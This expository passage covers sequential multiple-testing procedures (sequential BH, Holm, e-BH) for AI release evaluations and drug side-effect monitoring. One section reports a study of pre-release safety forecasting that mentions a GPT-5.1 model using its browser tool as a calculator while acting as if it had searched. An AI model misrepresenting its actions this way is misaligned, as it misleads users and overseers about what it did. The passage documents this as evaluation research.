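Before the developer has declared anything, a metric that qualifies on its own must reach the highest boundary, 5.99. An acceptable metric has at most a 0.0025 chance of reaching it, which is the Bonferroni threshold for a familywise error rate of 5% across twenty metrics. Although the developer chose a procedure that bounds the FDR, a lone first declaration must meet this stricter familywise standard.

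FDR control helps only when several metrics look bad at the same time. A single metric with six failures qualifies only up to the 35th prompt, but two metrics with six failures each qualify together up to the 69th. If both have a true failure rate of 3%, the lower boundary reduces the number of prompts each needs by about 50 on average.

When no metric is failing, the FDR equals the familywise error rate, and halting doesn't change it because every declaration is false and V/R is 1 from the first one. When some metrics are failing, halting can raise the FDR. Suppose a test falsely declares an acceptable metric failing and would then have correctly declared six others failing. V/R would be 1/7 in a full run, but it is 1 if the test halts at the first declaration, because the six correct ones are never made.

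The proof for independent metrics does not apply to the halted run, because the stopping time depends on all the metrics. The looser bound for dependent metrics still applies, but for twenty metrics it is 0.18 instead of 0.05.

A developer who always halts at the first failure would do better to ignore the group boundaries and wait for any single total to reach 5.99. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 20 × 0.0025, or 5%, regardless of how the metrics depend on each other. This rule delays the halt by about 50 prompts when two metrics fail together, and by somewhat more when many do.

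### Metrics left undecided

A metric is not cleared just because the developer has not declared it failing. In the running example, no metric can clear before the 113th prompt, even with a perfect record. Suppose one metric records its seventh failure at the 90th prompt, the developer halts all testing, and five of the other nineteen metrics are also failing. The developer has cleared no metrics, so S and the fraction U/max(S, 1) are both 0, and the FNR bound holds trivially. But if the report listed the other nineteen metrics as passed, 26% of them would be failing.

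Halting also saves less testing when only one metric is failing. A total that rises at the average rate for a 3% failure rate needs about 450 prompts to reach 5.99, and by then the developer may have cleared many of the acceptable metrics. Halting saves more when several metrics fail, because the first of several totals to cross the threshold tends to do so sooner than a single total would, but the undecided metrics then also contain the most undetected failures.

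### A low FNR when failures are rare

If one metric in a hundred is failing, a developer who clears them all without testing misses every failure but has an FNR of only 1%. The FNR measures how far a clearance can be trusted, and when 99 metrics in 100 are fine, a clearance is likely to be correct even without testing.

Bartroff and Song's theorem is stronger than a fixed limit on the FNR because its bound falls as the share of failing metrics falls. With one failure in a hundred metrics and β = 0.10, the bound is 0.001, which a procedure that cleared everything would violate. The theorem also limits the number of missed failures, by an inequality in He and Bartroff. The developer can clear at most K metrics, so U/S is never less than U/K. If the expected value of U/S is at most (K₁/K)β, the expected number of missed failures is therefore at most K₁β. With one failing metric and β = 0.10,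 the chance of missing it is at most 10%.

This derivation needs independent streams. The type II error limit on each metric gives the same 10% under any dependence between streams. That limit still holds after a global halt, because halting can only remove later chances to clear a failing metric.

If the chance of wrongly clearing each failing metric is limited to 10%, the chance of clearing at least one of six failing metrics can still be as high as 47% if the errors are independent, and 60% if they never coincide. For a release decision, one missed failure may be as bad as several.

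### Limits on making any error at all

The familywise error rate has a type II counterpart, the probability of clearing at least one failing metric. According to Bartroff and Song's *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling Type I and II Familywise Error* (2013), De and Baron introduced the first sequential procedures that bound both rates, in 2012. Their intersection scheme keeps testing every metric until all the totals lie outside a fixed interval at the same time. For twenty metrics and limits of 5% and 10% on the two rates, an interval from −5.30 to 5.99 is enough. Each metric then has at most one twentieth of each error allowance, so the bounds hold under any dependence between the metrics. But the scheme can't halt at the first failure, because even a metric with a total of 15 has to wait until the other nineteen totals are outside the interval too.

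Bartroff and Song's alternative, the sequential Holm procedure, lets each stream stop separately. Like sequential BH, it has twenty upper and twenty lower boundaries, but Bₛ allows a type I error of α/(K − s + 1) instead of sα/K, and Aₛ changes in the same way. The boundaries relax much more slowly than under sequential BH, so the second declaration needs a total of 5.94 instead of 5.29, and the tenth needs 5.39 instead of 3.68.

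The procedure is also step-down. The developer starts by comparing the highest total with its boundary, moves to the next-highest total and the next boundary only if the first total reaches its own, and stops at the first total that falls short. Other high totals can't make up for a highest total that misses its boundary, so the first declaration always meets the Bonferroni threshold.

The procedure needs no assumption about how the metrics depend on one another, because its error bounds come from adding probabilities. When the developer first clears a failing metric, all earlier clearances were correct, so there were at most K − K₁ of them, and the lower boundary in use has an index of at most K − K₁ + 1. At that index, each failing metric has at most a β/K₁ chance of being wrongly cleared. Adding these chances over the K₁ failing metrics gives at most a β chance of wrongly clearing any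 of them. The argument for false declarations is the same with the roles reversed, and *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling Familywise Error* (2013) derives both bounds from one general theorem.

Bartroff and Song tested the sequential Holm procedure on the same kind of success-or-failure data as sequential BH. The limits were again 0.05 and 0.20, but they applied to the familywise errors. The table gives the average total number of observations for twenty independent streams, alongside the earlier figures for sequential BH.

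| True null hypotheses | Sequential BH | Sequential Holm | Sequential Bonferroni | Intersection scheme | Fixed-sample Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 764 | 1,130 | 1,251 | 3,096 | 2,860 |
| 10 | 892 | 1,273 | 1,337 | 3,406 | 3,040 |
| 4 | 965 | 1,333 | 1,422 | 3,344 | 2,740 |

The familywise guarantees require 38% to 48% more data than FDR and FNR limits of the same size. In the running example, twenty correct decisions with these guarantees would take about 10,000 prompts by a rough calculation, compared with 6,000 for sequential BH. Most of the benefit comes from letting streams stop separately. Sequential Bonferroni, which runs an SPRT on each stream with fixed limits of α/K and β/K, needs only 5% to 11% more observations than sequential Holm.

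The intersection scheme would look better in an audit that scores each transcript on every metric, because its 3,096 observations would come from only about 155 transcripts. But it was very conservative, with familywise error rates of 0.006 and 0.011 when sixteen null hypotheses were true, compared with 0.035 and 0.067 for sequential Holm.

### Rules that stop every stream together

The gap rule, which He and Bartroff credit to a 2017 paper by Song and Fellouris, also stops all streams together. The developer must know in advance how many metrics are failing, and that number must be at least 1. This makes the rule useless for the basic release question, because a developer who knows that at least one metric is failing already has the answer.

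Song and Fellouris's gap-intersection rule needs only a lower and an upper limit on the number of failures, and the lower limit can be zero. Suppose the developer is sure that at most three of the twenty metrics are failing. Testing can stop when every total is outside the interval from −5.30 to 5.99 and no more than three are positive. It can also stop when the third-highest total is at least 5.99 and the fourth-highest is at least 6.40 below it. In that case, the other seventeen totals don't have to fall to −5.30, because the developer has already ruled out a fourth failure. If the developer is wrong and a fourth metric is failing, the guarantee no longer holds.

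Song and Fellouris designed both rules to bound the familywise errors. He and Bartroff showed that the rules can also bound the FDR and FNR, and that the ratio of their average sample size to the smallest possible approaches 1 as the error limits shrink. The error bounds require independent streams. He and Bartroff's method relies on the FDR being at most the familywise error rate and at least that rate divided by K. They bound the FDR by bounding the familywise error at the same level with the same thresholds, so a developer who asks only for the weaker guarantee does not get a shorter test.

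Liu and Song proved that several rules of this type are close to the best possible when streams are independent. As the error limits shrink towards zero, the average sample size stays within a fixed amount of the minimum. That minimum includes a term that grows with the square root of the logarithm of 1/α, because many totals have to cross their boundaries together.

Roy and colleagues base their tests on the probability that a null hypothesis is true given the data so far, which they call the local false discovery rate. Testing stops once every metric is on either the reject list or the accept list and each list's average error probability is below its limit. The practical version assumes a two-group model, in which each metric has the same probability of failing, independently of the others, and results come from one distribution for all failing metrics and another for all acceptable ones.

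This rule has a serious problem when few metrics are failing, because it can clear a metric that has failed several prompts. Suppose the developer knows that 5% of metrics are failing and allows an FNR of 10%. Before any testing, accepting all twenty metrics gives an average error probability of 5%, which is already below the limit. Roy and colleagues begin with a small pilot sample. Suppose it has ten prompts per metric, and seventeen metrics pass every prompt, two fail once and one fails twice. The probability that a metric is failing is now about 4%, 12% or 29% for these three groups, and the average over all twenty is 6%. The rule stops and clears every metric, including the one that failed two of its ten prompts. This is correct behaviour for a test that bounds only the FDR and FNR.

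Roy (2025), in *Large-scale Asymptotics in Fixed-sample and Sequential Multiple Testing*, developed versions in which streams stop separately and reported that they needed substantially smaller total samples than sequential BH in simulations. As streams stop separately, the metrics still under test become too few to estimate the model's parameters reliably, so Roy combined separate and common stopping for hypotheses that involve unknown parameters.

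| Procedure | Errors it bounds | What the developer must know or assume | Do streams stop together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential BH | FDR and FNR | Independence, for the tighter bounds | No |
| Intersection scheme | Both familywise errors | Nothing about dependence | Yes |
| Sequential Holm | Both familywise errors | Nothing about dependence | No |
| Gap rule | Both familywise errors, and so FDR and FNR | Independence and the exact number of failures | Yes |
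| Gap-intersection rule | Both familywise errors, and so FDR and FNR | Independence and a range for the number of failures | Yes |
| Local-FDR tests | FDR and FNR, averaged over which metrics are failing | Two-group model; the version that estimates it also needs very many metrics | Yes in Roy and colleagues; either in Roy |

### Unsafe until shown otherwise

In all these procedures, the null hypothesis is that each metric is fine. A developer can instead make the null hypothesis for each metric a failure rate of at least 3%, so that rejecting it clears the metric. The model then counts as unsafe until the developer has rejected the null on all twenty metrics.

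A release test that halts at the first failure needs no correction for the number of metrics. If a model has a failing metric, the developer can release it only if that metric passes by mistake. If the chance of such a mistake is at most 10% for each metric, the chance of releasing a model with any failing metric is also at most 10%, however many metrics there are and however they depend on each other. The same reasoning applies to a medical test that must reach both a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity. *Statistical inference for diagnostic test accuracy studies with multiple comparisons* describes a rule that holds each comparison to the full significance level because the medical test has to pass both.

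The correction now applies to false alarms instead. If each acceptable metric had a 95% chance of clearing and the metrics were independent, all twenty would clear only 36% of the time. To keep the chance of blocking a good model below 5%, the developer has to limit each metric's false alarm probability to 0.0025, which again gives a boundary of 5.99.

In a simple release test, the developer runs an SPRT on each metric with boundaries at −2.30 and 5.99, halts as soon as any metric's total reaches the upper boundary, and releases the model only after clearing every metric. The chance of halting is at most 5% if no metric has a true failure rate above 1%, and the chance of release is at most 10% if any metric has a rate of 3% or more. Both limits hold under any dependence between metrics, provided the results within each stream are independent. By Wald's formulas, clearing a metric with a true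 failure rate of 1% takes about 250 prompts on average, or about 5,000 for twenty such metrics. The test uses neither the FDR nor the FNR, and after a halt it provides no verdict on the metrics still under test.

The protection weakens if the developer repeats the test after each halt. Suppose a metric has a true failure rate of 3%, and the developer's changes between rounds do not affect it. The metric has up to a 10% chance of clearing in each round, and up to a 41% chance of clearing at least once in five independent rounds. The same problem affects the diagnostic example. Its rule limits the chance of a wrong verdict on one candidate test but does not bound the familywise error rate when researchers compare several. A developer who plans for at most five rounds could allow a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a metric in each. A metric with no failures would then need 192 passes to clear,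 up from 113.

### A preregistered limit on unknown failures

In the cases so far, the developer knew which metrics to test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI applied a reversed null to kinds of failure that nobody had yet described. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and had a candidate model write the next reply. They then audited the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and used them to predict how often known kinds would occur after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models.

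The researchers registered three hypotheses on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Two concerned the accuracy of their forecasts for 20 categories of misbehaviour. The third, H3, was that no novel type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a certain prevalence. On 20 April, after the release but before any of them had looked at the outcomes, they registered improved forecasts and left the hypotheses unchanged.

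To work out the prevalence for H3, they assumed that there were at most M = 10 novel types and that their audit would find any type that appeared at least m = 10 times in the sample. They set a familywise budget of α = 0.05 for missing any type at or above the threshold. With N sampled replies, the threshold θ* is the smallest prevalence for which

P(Binomial(N, θ*) < m) ≤ α/M.

Here α/M is 0.005. The sample held about 700,000 replies from between one and three weeks after release. For events this rare, the count follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly, and a Poisson count with a mean of 20.0 has a 0.5% chance of falling below 10. So θ* is 20/700,000, or 0.00286%, about one reply in 35,000. The ten types, at 0.5% each, use up the 5% budget, which bounds the type II familywise error, the chance of missing at least one failure.

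Williams and colleagues found no novel type in their audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic, so on the stated assumptions they could reject the claim that some novel type was at or above the threshold. They had planned to draw no such conclusion if they found one. Like the developer who halts the test, they would then have had one known failure and no conclusion about the rest.

Allowing for ten types changes the threshold little, since it would be 0.0022% for a single type and 0.0034% for a hundred. The assumption about the audit matters far more. If the audit could reliably find only types that appeared 100 times, the threshold would rise to 0.018%. If it overlooked one type in ten even after ten appearances, the chance of missing any given type at the threshold would be about 10%, twice the budget for all ten types combined.

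The evidence that the audit is this sensitive comes from one case. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, and the researchers later found that an audit of simulated replies would have caught this "calculator hacking" before release. They call this evidence limited because the behaviour was relatively common. In GPT-5.4's production traffic, it occurred in 35.2 replies per 100,000, about twelve times the H3 threshold.

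H3 concerns traffic after release, and a simulation run before release can be much less sensitive. The simulated deployment of GPT-5.4 predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was about 21 times as high. If the behaviour had been new, 700,000 simulated replies would have contained about 12 cases instead of about 246, with a one in four chance of containing fewer than the ten cases the audit is assumed to need. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove.

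The other two hypotheses had mixed results. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor (p = 0.66). They were more accurate than forecasts based on OpenAI's existing tests with deliberately difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes and do not treat this result as confirmatory. Across the releases, when the rate of a disallowed-content category changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

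The H3 bound covers only the traffic that the researchers sampled, which excluded business accounts, the API, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. It also doesn't rule out serious rare failures, since a type just below the threshold could still appear 28 times in a million replies. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it at least once. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misalignment is likely and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. This would not help with failures that only a new model's capabilities make possible and that old conversations never elicit.

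## Drug side-effect monitoring: streams that depend on each other

Drug regulators face the monitoring problem on a much larger scale than AI developers do. The United Kingdom set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, in response to the thalidomide disaster, to collect voluntary reports of suspected side effects. It receives more than 20,000 reports a year on thousands of drugs. The streams of reports on different drugs are related, because similar drugs tend to cause similar problems, but nobody can say exactly how. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (Hankin and Bartroff, 2024) therefore presents sequential tests whose error bounds hold however the streams are related, and applies them to simulated Yellow Card data.

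### The price of allowing any dependence

If the streams can depend on each other in any way, the error bounds that Bartroff and Song proved for sequential BH are looser by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, where K is the number of streams. This factor grows slowly, from 3.6 for 20 streams to 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000.

To restore the 5% bound, a developer can divide α by the factor, which is about 3.6 for twenty metrics. This raises every upper boundary by ln 3.6, or about 1.28, so a metric with a 3% failure rate needs roughly 97 more prompts. Restoring the FNR bound moves every lower boundary down by the same amount, so a metric with a 1% failure rate needs about 139 more. With both changes, the case with fourteen acceptable and six failing metrics would take about 8,500 prompts instead of 6,000.

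Two metrics are enough to show where the factor comes from. Suppose one is acceptable and the other is failing, and the developer applies the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which requires a p-value of α/2 for a lone declaration and α for a pair. Suppose also that the failing metric looks fine whenever the acceptable metric's p-value is below α/2. The developer then declares only the acceptable metric, so V/R is 1. When the acceptable metric's p-value is between α/2 and α, the failing metric looks clearly bad and the developer declares both, so V/R is 1/2. Each case has probability α/2, so the FDR is α/2 + α/4 = 3α/4. Under independence it would be α/2, so dependence multiplies it by 1 + 1/2. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, gives 3α/4 as the worst case for such a pair. If the two test statistics must be jointly normal,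 the worst case falls to about 5α/8 for small α.

Guo and Rao (2008), in *On control of the false discovery rate under no assumption of dependency*, proved that the factor is sharp for tests on a fixed sample, meaning some joint distribution of p-values reaches the bound exactly. When all twenty metrics are acceptable and α is 0.05, their construction produces a false alarm on exactly one metric 5% of the time, on exactly two 2.5% of the time, on exactly three 1.7% of the time, and so on, down to 0.25% for all twenty. When n metrics are flagged together, they share a p-value that is low enough to flag n metrics but too high to flag n − 1. Each metric taken alone behaves normally, but the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%. Real metrics are unlikely to depend on each other in this way, and Guo and Rao report a referee's remark that the general version of the example is very artificial.

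Bartroff and Song proved the upper bound for sequential data but did not prove that any case reaches it. A single look at a fixed sample is a special case of their rejective procedure, so Guo and Rao's example shows that no smaller factor can hold for every sampling plan. The example does not show how close twenty SPRTs, updated one prompt at a time, could come to the worst case.

### A step-down procedure with a smaller factor

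Hankin and Bartroff reduce the factor by changing the order in which the developer considers the metrics. Their algorithm, which comes from Bartroff, uses the same kind of boundaries as sequential BH. With r metrics already declared failing and c cleared, it works as follows:

1. Test all undecided metrics in step until one total reaches the upper boundary with index r + 1 or the lower boundary with index c + 1.
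2. Declare the metric with the highest total failing if that total reaches the upper boundary with index r + 1. Compare the next-highest total with the boundary with index r + 2, and continue until a total falls short.
3. Clear metrics in the same way, starting from the lowest total and the lower boundary with index c + 1.
4. Update r and c, and continue testing until every metric has a decision.

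Earlier, four metrics with totals of 4.67 qualified together under sequential BH. None of them would here, because the highest total must reach the strictest boundary before the others can qualify.

Let αⱼ be the type I error allowed at the j-th boundary, with α₀ = 0, and let m be the number of acceptable metrics. Under any dependence between streams, the FDR is at most

D(α, m) = m × [ Σ (αⱼ − αⱼ₋₁)/j + (K − m) × Σ (αⱼ − αⱼ₋₁)/(j(j − 1)) ],

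where the first sum runs from j = 1 to K − m + 1 and the second covers the remaining values of j up to K. The developer doesn't know m, so the working bound D(α) is the largest value over all possible m. For twenty metrics with the usual levels αⱼ = jα/K, the worst case is sixteen acceptable metrics and four failing ones. The formula then gives 16/20 × (2.283 + 0.6) × α, or 2.31α, compared with 3.6α for the step-up rule.

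The bound is smaller because, for an acceptable metric to be the only false declaration at rank j, j − 1 failing metrics must have higher totals. With four failing metrics, this is possible only up to rank five. From rank six on, several acceptable metrics have to be declared together, and some of them must have passed stricter boundaries. The relative advantage shrinks as the number of streams grows. The factor is 3.5 instead of 5.2 for 100 streams, and 5.5 instead of 7.5 for 1,000.

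D is proportional to the levels, so the developer can guarantee an FDR of q by multiplying every level by q/D(α). In the running example, this divides the usual levels by 2.31, which raises the upper boundaries by 0.84. The open-ended version of the procedure bounds the FNR in the same way, using the type II levels instead. The truncated version, for tests with a maximum length, bounds only the FDR.

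Hankin and Bartroff also consider the positive false discovery rate, the expected value of V/R among runs with at least one declaration. A developer who has just seen an alarm might find this rate more relevant. But it equals 1 whenever all the metrics are fine, and their bound on it requires a known lower limit on the chance of at least one declaration.

The sequential Holm procedure is also valid under any dependence between metrics, and it is often the better choice for a small set of them. Its bound on the familywise error rate also bounds the FDR. The table gives the totals needed for twenty metrics when the limits are 5% for false declarations and 10% for wrong clearances.

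| Declaration | Corrected sequential BH | Hankin and Bartroff | Sequential Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.27 | 6.83 | 5.99 |
| 2nd | 6.58 | 6.13 | 5.94 |
| 3rd | 6.17 | 5.73 | 5.88 |
| 6th | 5.48 | 5.03 | 5.70 |
| 10th | 4.97 | 4.52 | 5.39 |

Sequential BH checks only the total in a group's last row, while the two step-down procedures check every row from the top. Hankin and Bartroff's boundaries, averaged over the declarations, are lower than Holm's only if at least five metrics fail. Guo and Rao's own example, with eight hypotheses from a hypertension trial, is consistent with this. Their fixed-sample step-down rule rejected four hypotheses, while the corrected step-up rule rejected two. Holm's procedure rejects the same four as the step-down rule, although one p-value exactly equals its threshold.

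With thousands of streams and many real signals, the comparison reverses. For 1,800 streams and a 5% limit, Hankin and Bartroff's procedure needs a total of 12.3 for its first declaration, compared with 10.5 for Holm, but only 7.7 for its hundredth, compared with 10.4 for Holm.

### Simulations with correlated streams

Hankin and Bartroff tested the open-ended procedure on ten streams with an FDR limit of 0.25 and an FNR limit of 0.15. One set of simulations used pass/fail data with failure rates of 5% and 15%, which are closer to safety metrics than the 40% and 60% in Bartroff and Song's study. The other used counts with averages of 1.5 and 2.0. Guarantees already existed for positive dependence, so they generated the data from normal variables with a correlation of −0.6 between neighbouring streams. They then found the fixed sample size at which an ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg test had the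 same FNR as the open-ended procedure. Some of the results for pass/fail data follow.

| True null hypotheses | FDR | FNR | Observations per stream, sequential | Observations per stream, fixed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.079 | 39.8 | 105 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 50.5 | 97 | 48% |
| 9 | 0.109 | 0.007 | 55.1 | 113 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.168 | 0 | 55.2 | – | – |

Across both kinds of data, the procedure reduced the average sample size by about 45% to 65%. The reductions were largest when most null hypotheses were false, but they were still 51% and 59% when nine of the ten null hypotheses were true, which is closer to a normal safety test. With failure rates of 1% and 3%, the procedure would need about five times as many observations to reach the same strength of evidence.

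With ten streams, rescaling divides the levels by 1.84, so if all ten null hypotheses are true, the FDR should be at most 0.25/1.84, or 0.136. The simulated rates were 0.168 for pass/fail data and 0.172 for counts, each with a standard error of 0.012. Both are below the requested 0.25 but above this bound. A likely reason is that Hankin and Bartroff recommend the inward shift of 0.583 for all their examples, not only for continuous measurements. Rescaling moves each boundary outwards by ln 1.84, or 0.61, so the shift almost cancels it. A developer with pass/fail results should leave out the shift.

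The pass/fail simulations also barely test negative dependence. Two events that each happen 5% of the time can't have a correlation below −0.053, since the chance of both happening can't be less than zero. Counts can be much more negatively correlated, so the simulations that use them are the better test. However, those simulations cover only one pattern of correlation among ten streams.

### Amnesia reports on 1,800 drugs

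For the Yellow Card application, Hankin and Bartroff downloaded summary reports on about 2,800 drugs, with data up to February 2016, and chose amnesia as the side effect to monitor. The regulator did not release the exact dates of individual reports, so they calculated each drug's average yearly number of amnesia reports and other reports, and simulated future years from those averages.

For each drug, they tested the share of its reports that mention amnesia. The null hypothesis was that this share is at or below the database median, and the alternative was that it is at or above the 90th percentile. The error guarantees don't cover the 40% of drugs between these two thresholds. They applied the open-ended procedure to the 1,800 drugs with the most reports, with an FDR limit of 0.05 and an FNR limit of 0.15. To make the correlations medically plausible, they used BioGPT, a language model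 trained on biomedical articles, to sort the drugs into 15 groups, and correlated the reports within each group.

The results come from a single run because the simulation was so slow. The first fifteen drugs to be cleared were all cleared within four simulated years, starting with bupropion and clozapine after one year. Detections took much longer. The first was the sleeping pill zopiclone in year 7, followed by the cholesterol drug simvastatin in year 9 and another sleeping pill, zolpidem, in year 13. Gabapentin was detected in year 25, atorvastatin in year 31, and retigabine, the fifteenth, in year 44. Most drugs in the database had less than ten years of reports, so for most of them a signal of this kind would have come too late.

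Earlier medical studies had linked some of the detected drugs to amnesia, but Hankin and Bartroff draw no medical conclusions. The run shows that the procedure can handle 1,800 streams. Measuring how often the detections are wrong would take many runs, and this one also can't show how well the procedure works on real reports, whose rates change over time.

### Shared prompts, shared graders and missing denominators

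The guarantee for dependent streams carries over well to AI evaluations in which one transcript supplies results for many metrics. Hankin and Bartroff allow streams to overlap in any way, and even to be identical, which amounts to testing many hypotheses on one source of data. A judge that scores each transcript on twenty dimensions is an example. The bound still holds if the judge misreads a transcript and marks it down on five dimensions, shifting all five totals at once.

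Correcting for dependence does not fix a judge that consistently errs in one direction. Suppose a metric has a true failure rate of 1%, and the judge flags every failure but also 2% of acceptable replies. The recorded failure rate is then 2.98%, and the developer will probably declare the metric failing. If the judge is this strict on all twenty dimensions, the same will happen on each. The procedure has tested the recorded rates correctly, but the developer cares about the true rates. Checking a sample of the judge's decisions by hand would help more than a stricter boundary.

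Metrics that share a base model still produce independent streams if each metric has its own randomly drawn prompts and the developer samples each reply separately. This is true even when a single flaw in the model causes all the failures. Such a flaw can raise the true failure rates of several metrics at once, but the error bounds hold for any combination of true rates.

Yellow Card data have problems that a developer's own tests avoid. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs the scheme, warns against using the published numbers to compare the safety of different medicines. Reporting depends on how serious and recognisable a reaction is, how many people use the product, how much publicity it gets, and who bothers to report. Reports from community pharmacists fell by 14% between 2017 and 2018, and those from general practitioners by 4%, according to the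 MHRA's *Yellow Card* appeal to health professionals.

Because nobody counts how many patients take each drug and stay well, Hankin and Bartroff divide the amnesia reports by all reports on the same drug. This can mislead, because if news coverage of a rash doubles a drug's other reports, its amnesia share falls by almost half even though just as many patients lose their memory. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the MHRA combined vaccine reports with national usage data and anonymised health records, which can supply the missing denominator. An AI developer who runs a fixed set of prompts knows the denominator exactly, but user complaints after release have the same weaknesses as Yellow Card reports.

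### How much correction twenty metrics need

The factor of 3.6 protects against every possible form of dependence, including forms that evaluations are unlikely to produce. In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that the fixed-sample rule needs no correction under a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, bad results on an acceptable metric never make the other metrics look better. Bartroff and Song expect the same to hold for sequential data but have not proved it. Their simulations with correlated streams stayed within the bounds for independent streams.

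Independence among only the acceptable metrics doesn't guarantee that the FDR stays at or below α, as the example with two metrics shows. For fixed samples, *The FDR-Linking Theorem* (Su, 2018) bounds the FDR using only the dependence among the true null hypotheses, which here are the acceptable metrics. If these are independent and α is 0.05, the FDR can't exceed 0.20, however many metrics there are and however the failing ones behave.

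Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, studied a moderate form of dependence in which one hidden factor influences all the normally distributed test statistics. For one-sided tests with a nominal FDR of 5%, the true rate can reach at least 8.1%. This requires negative correlations, which arise in Lei's construction because the hidden factor pushes the acceptable metrics one way and the failing ones the other. Milder correlations have little effect. In an example by Wei with 199 acceptable metrics and one failing metric, a correlation of −0.3 between the failing metric and each of the others left the FDR just under 5%. Wei also proved an upper bound for every normal model, but for one-sided tests at this level it is 63%, which improves on the bound from the harmonic factor only beyond about 150,000 tests.

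Rare failures can produce only weak negative correlation between metrics. If two metrics with failure rates of 1% and 3% share their prompts, the correlation between their results can't be lower than about −0.02, even if the judge never marks a transcript as failing both. A stronger negative correlation would require an effect that persists through the run, such as a judge that repeatedly mislabels one kind of failure as another. That would also make the results within each stream depend on each other, and the error limits of the tests on individual metrics would stop holding first.

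For twenty metrics with rare failures and independently drawn prompts, the true FDR of uncorrected sequential BH is therefore probably much closer to 5% than to 18%. But the FDR is an average, and Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure*, note that dependence mainly affects how much the share of false declarations varies between runs. If the metrics are perfectly correlated, all the false alarms come at once. A developer who sees many metrics fail together should look for a common cause, such as a faulty prompt or judge, before counting them as separate findings. A developer who needs a proven 5% bound can use sequential Holm if few failures are likely, Hankin and Bartroff's procedure if many are, or e-BH, which avoids the factor.

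## One stopping rule for all streams: the stopped e-BH procedure

The e-BH procedure keeps the FDR at or below α no matter how the metrics depend on each other, without the factor of 3.6 in the general bound for sequential BH with twenty metrics. Wang and Ramdas (2020) introduced e-BH in *False discovery rate control with e-values* for e-values that an analyst has already computed. But a developer who monitors twenty metrics decides when to stop by looking at all of them, and a bet that is fair on one metric's own record may not stay fair when the decision to stop uses the others.

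### The thresholds and the proof

With K metrics, the developer sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least K/(αk), and declares that the k metrics with the largest e-values are failing. In the running example K/α is 400, so a metric declared alone needs $400, five declared together need $80 each, and all twenty need $20 each. The four metrics that sequential BH declared together earlier, with six failures each after 100 prompts, have $107 each. This exceeds the $100 each needed for four declarations, so e-BH declares them too.

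The proof takes a few lines. If the developer declares R metrics failing, each of them has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. Each false declaration adds 1/R to the share V/R. Therefore

V/R ≤ (α/K) × (the sum of the e-values of all acceptable metrics).

Each e-value in the sum has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most (K₀/K)α, where K₀ is the number of acceptable metrics. Expected values add in the same way whether or not the metrics are related, so the argument needs no assumption about dependence.

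| Metrics declared together | e-BH threshold | e-BH, log scale | Sequential BH | Sequential BH corrected for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 7.27 |
| 2 | $200 | 5.30 | 5.29 | 6.58 |
| 5 | $80 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 5.66 |
| 10 | $40 | 3.69 | 3.68 | 4.97 |
| 20 | $20 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 4.27 |

The e-BH thresholds match the uncorrected sequential BH boundaries to within 0.005 but give a stronger guarantee, because Bartroff and Song's conditions limit only the chance that an acceptable metric's total reaches each boundary. A total could meet all twenty limits by landing on each of the thresholds $400, $200, $133 and so on down to $20 with probability 1/400. Its average would then be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or $3.60, which is above the $1 limit for an e-value. The factor of 3.6 corrects for this possibility, which e-values exclude by definition.

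If a developer halts all testing at the first declaration, e-BH also guarantees an FDR of at most 0.05, provided the balances are still e-values when testing stops. The sequential BH theorem's bound for this case was 0.18.

E-BH gives no bound on the FNR because it accepts every metric it doesn't reject, including metrics with hardly any data. To clear metrics with a guarantee, the developer can apply e-BH a second time, to the separate bets against the claim that a metric's failure rate is 3% or more. A false discovery in this second application is a failing metric that the developer has cleared, so the FDR of the second application is the FNR. With β = 0.10, the thresholds for clearing again match those of sequential BH almost exactly, from $200 for a lone metric to $10 each for all twenty.

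### One stream's record and the record of all streams

In the stopped e-BH procedure, a developer recomputes e-BH after every observation and stops at a time of their choosing. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) studied this procedure in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*. The stopping rule can depend on the declarations themselves. For example, the developer could stop when e-BH first declares three metrics failing.

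Such a rule uses the global filtration, but most published e-processes test a single hypothesis, and their guarantee covers only the local one. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of e-process:

- A local e-process uses one stream's record, and its expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time based on that record.
- A global e-process may use the record of all streams, and its expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time based on the record of all streams.

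The proof of e-BH requires the expected values to be at most 1 when the developer stops. Global e-processes guarantee this. Local ones do if the streams are independent, but not in general.

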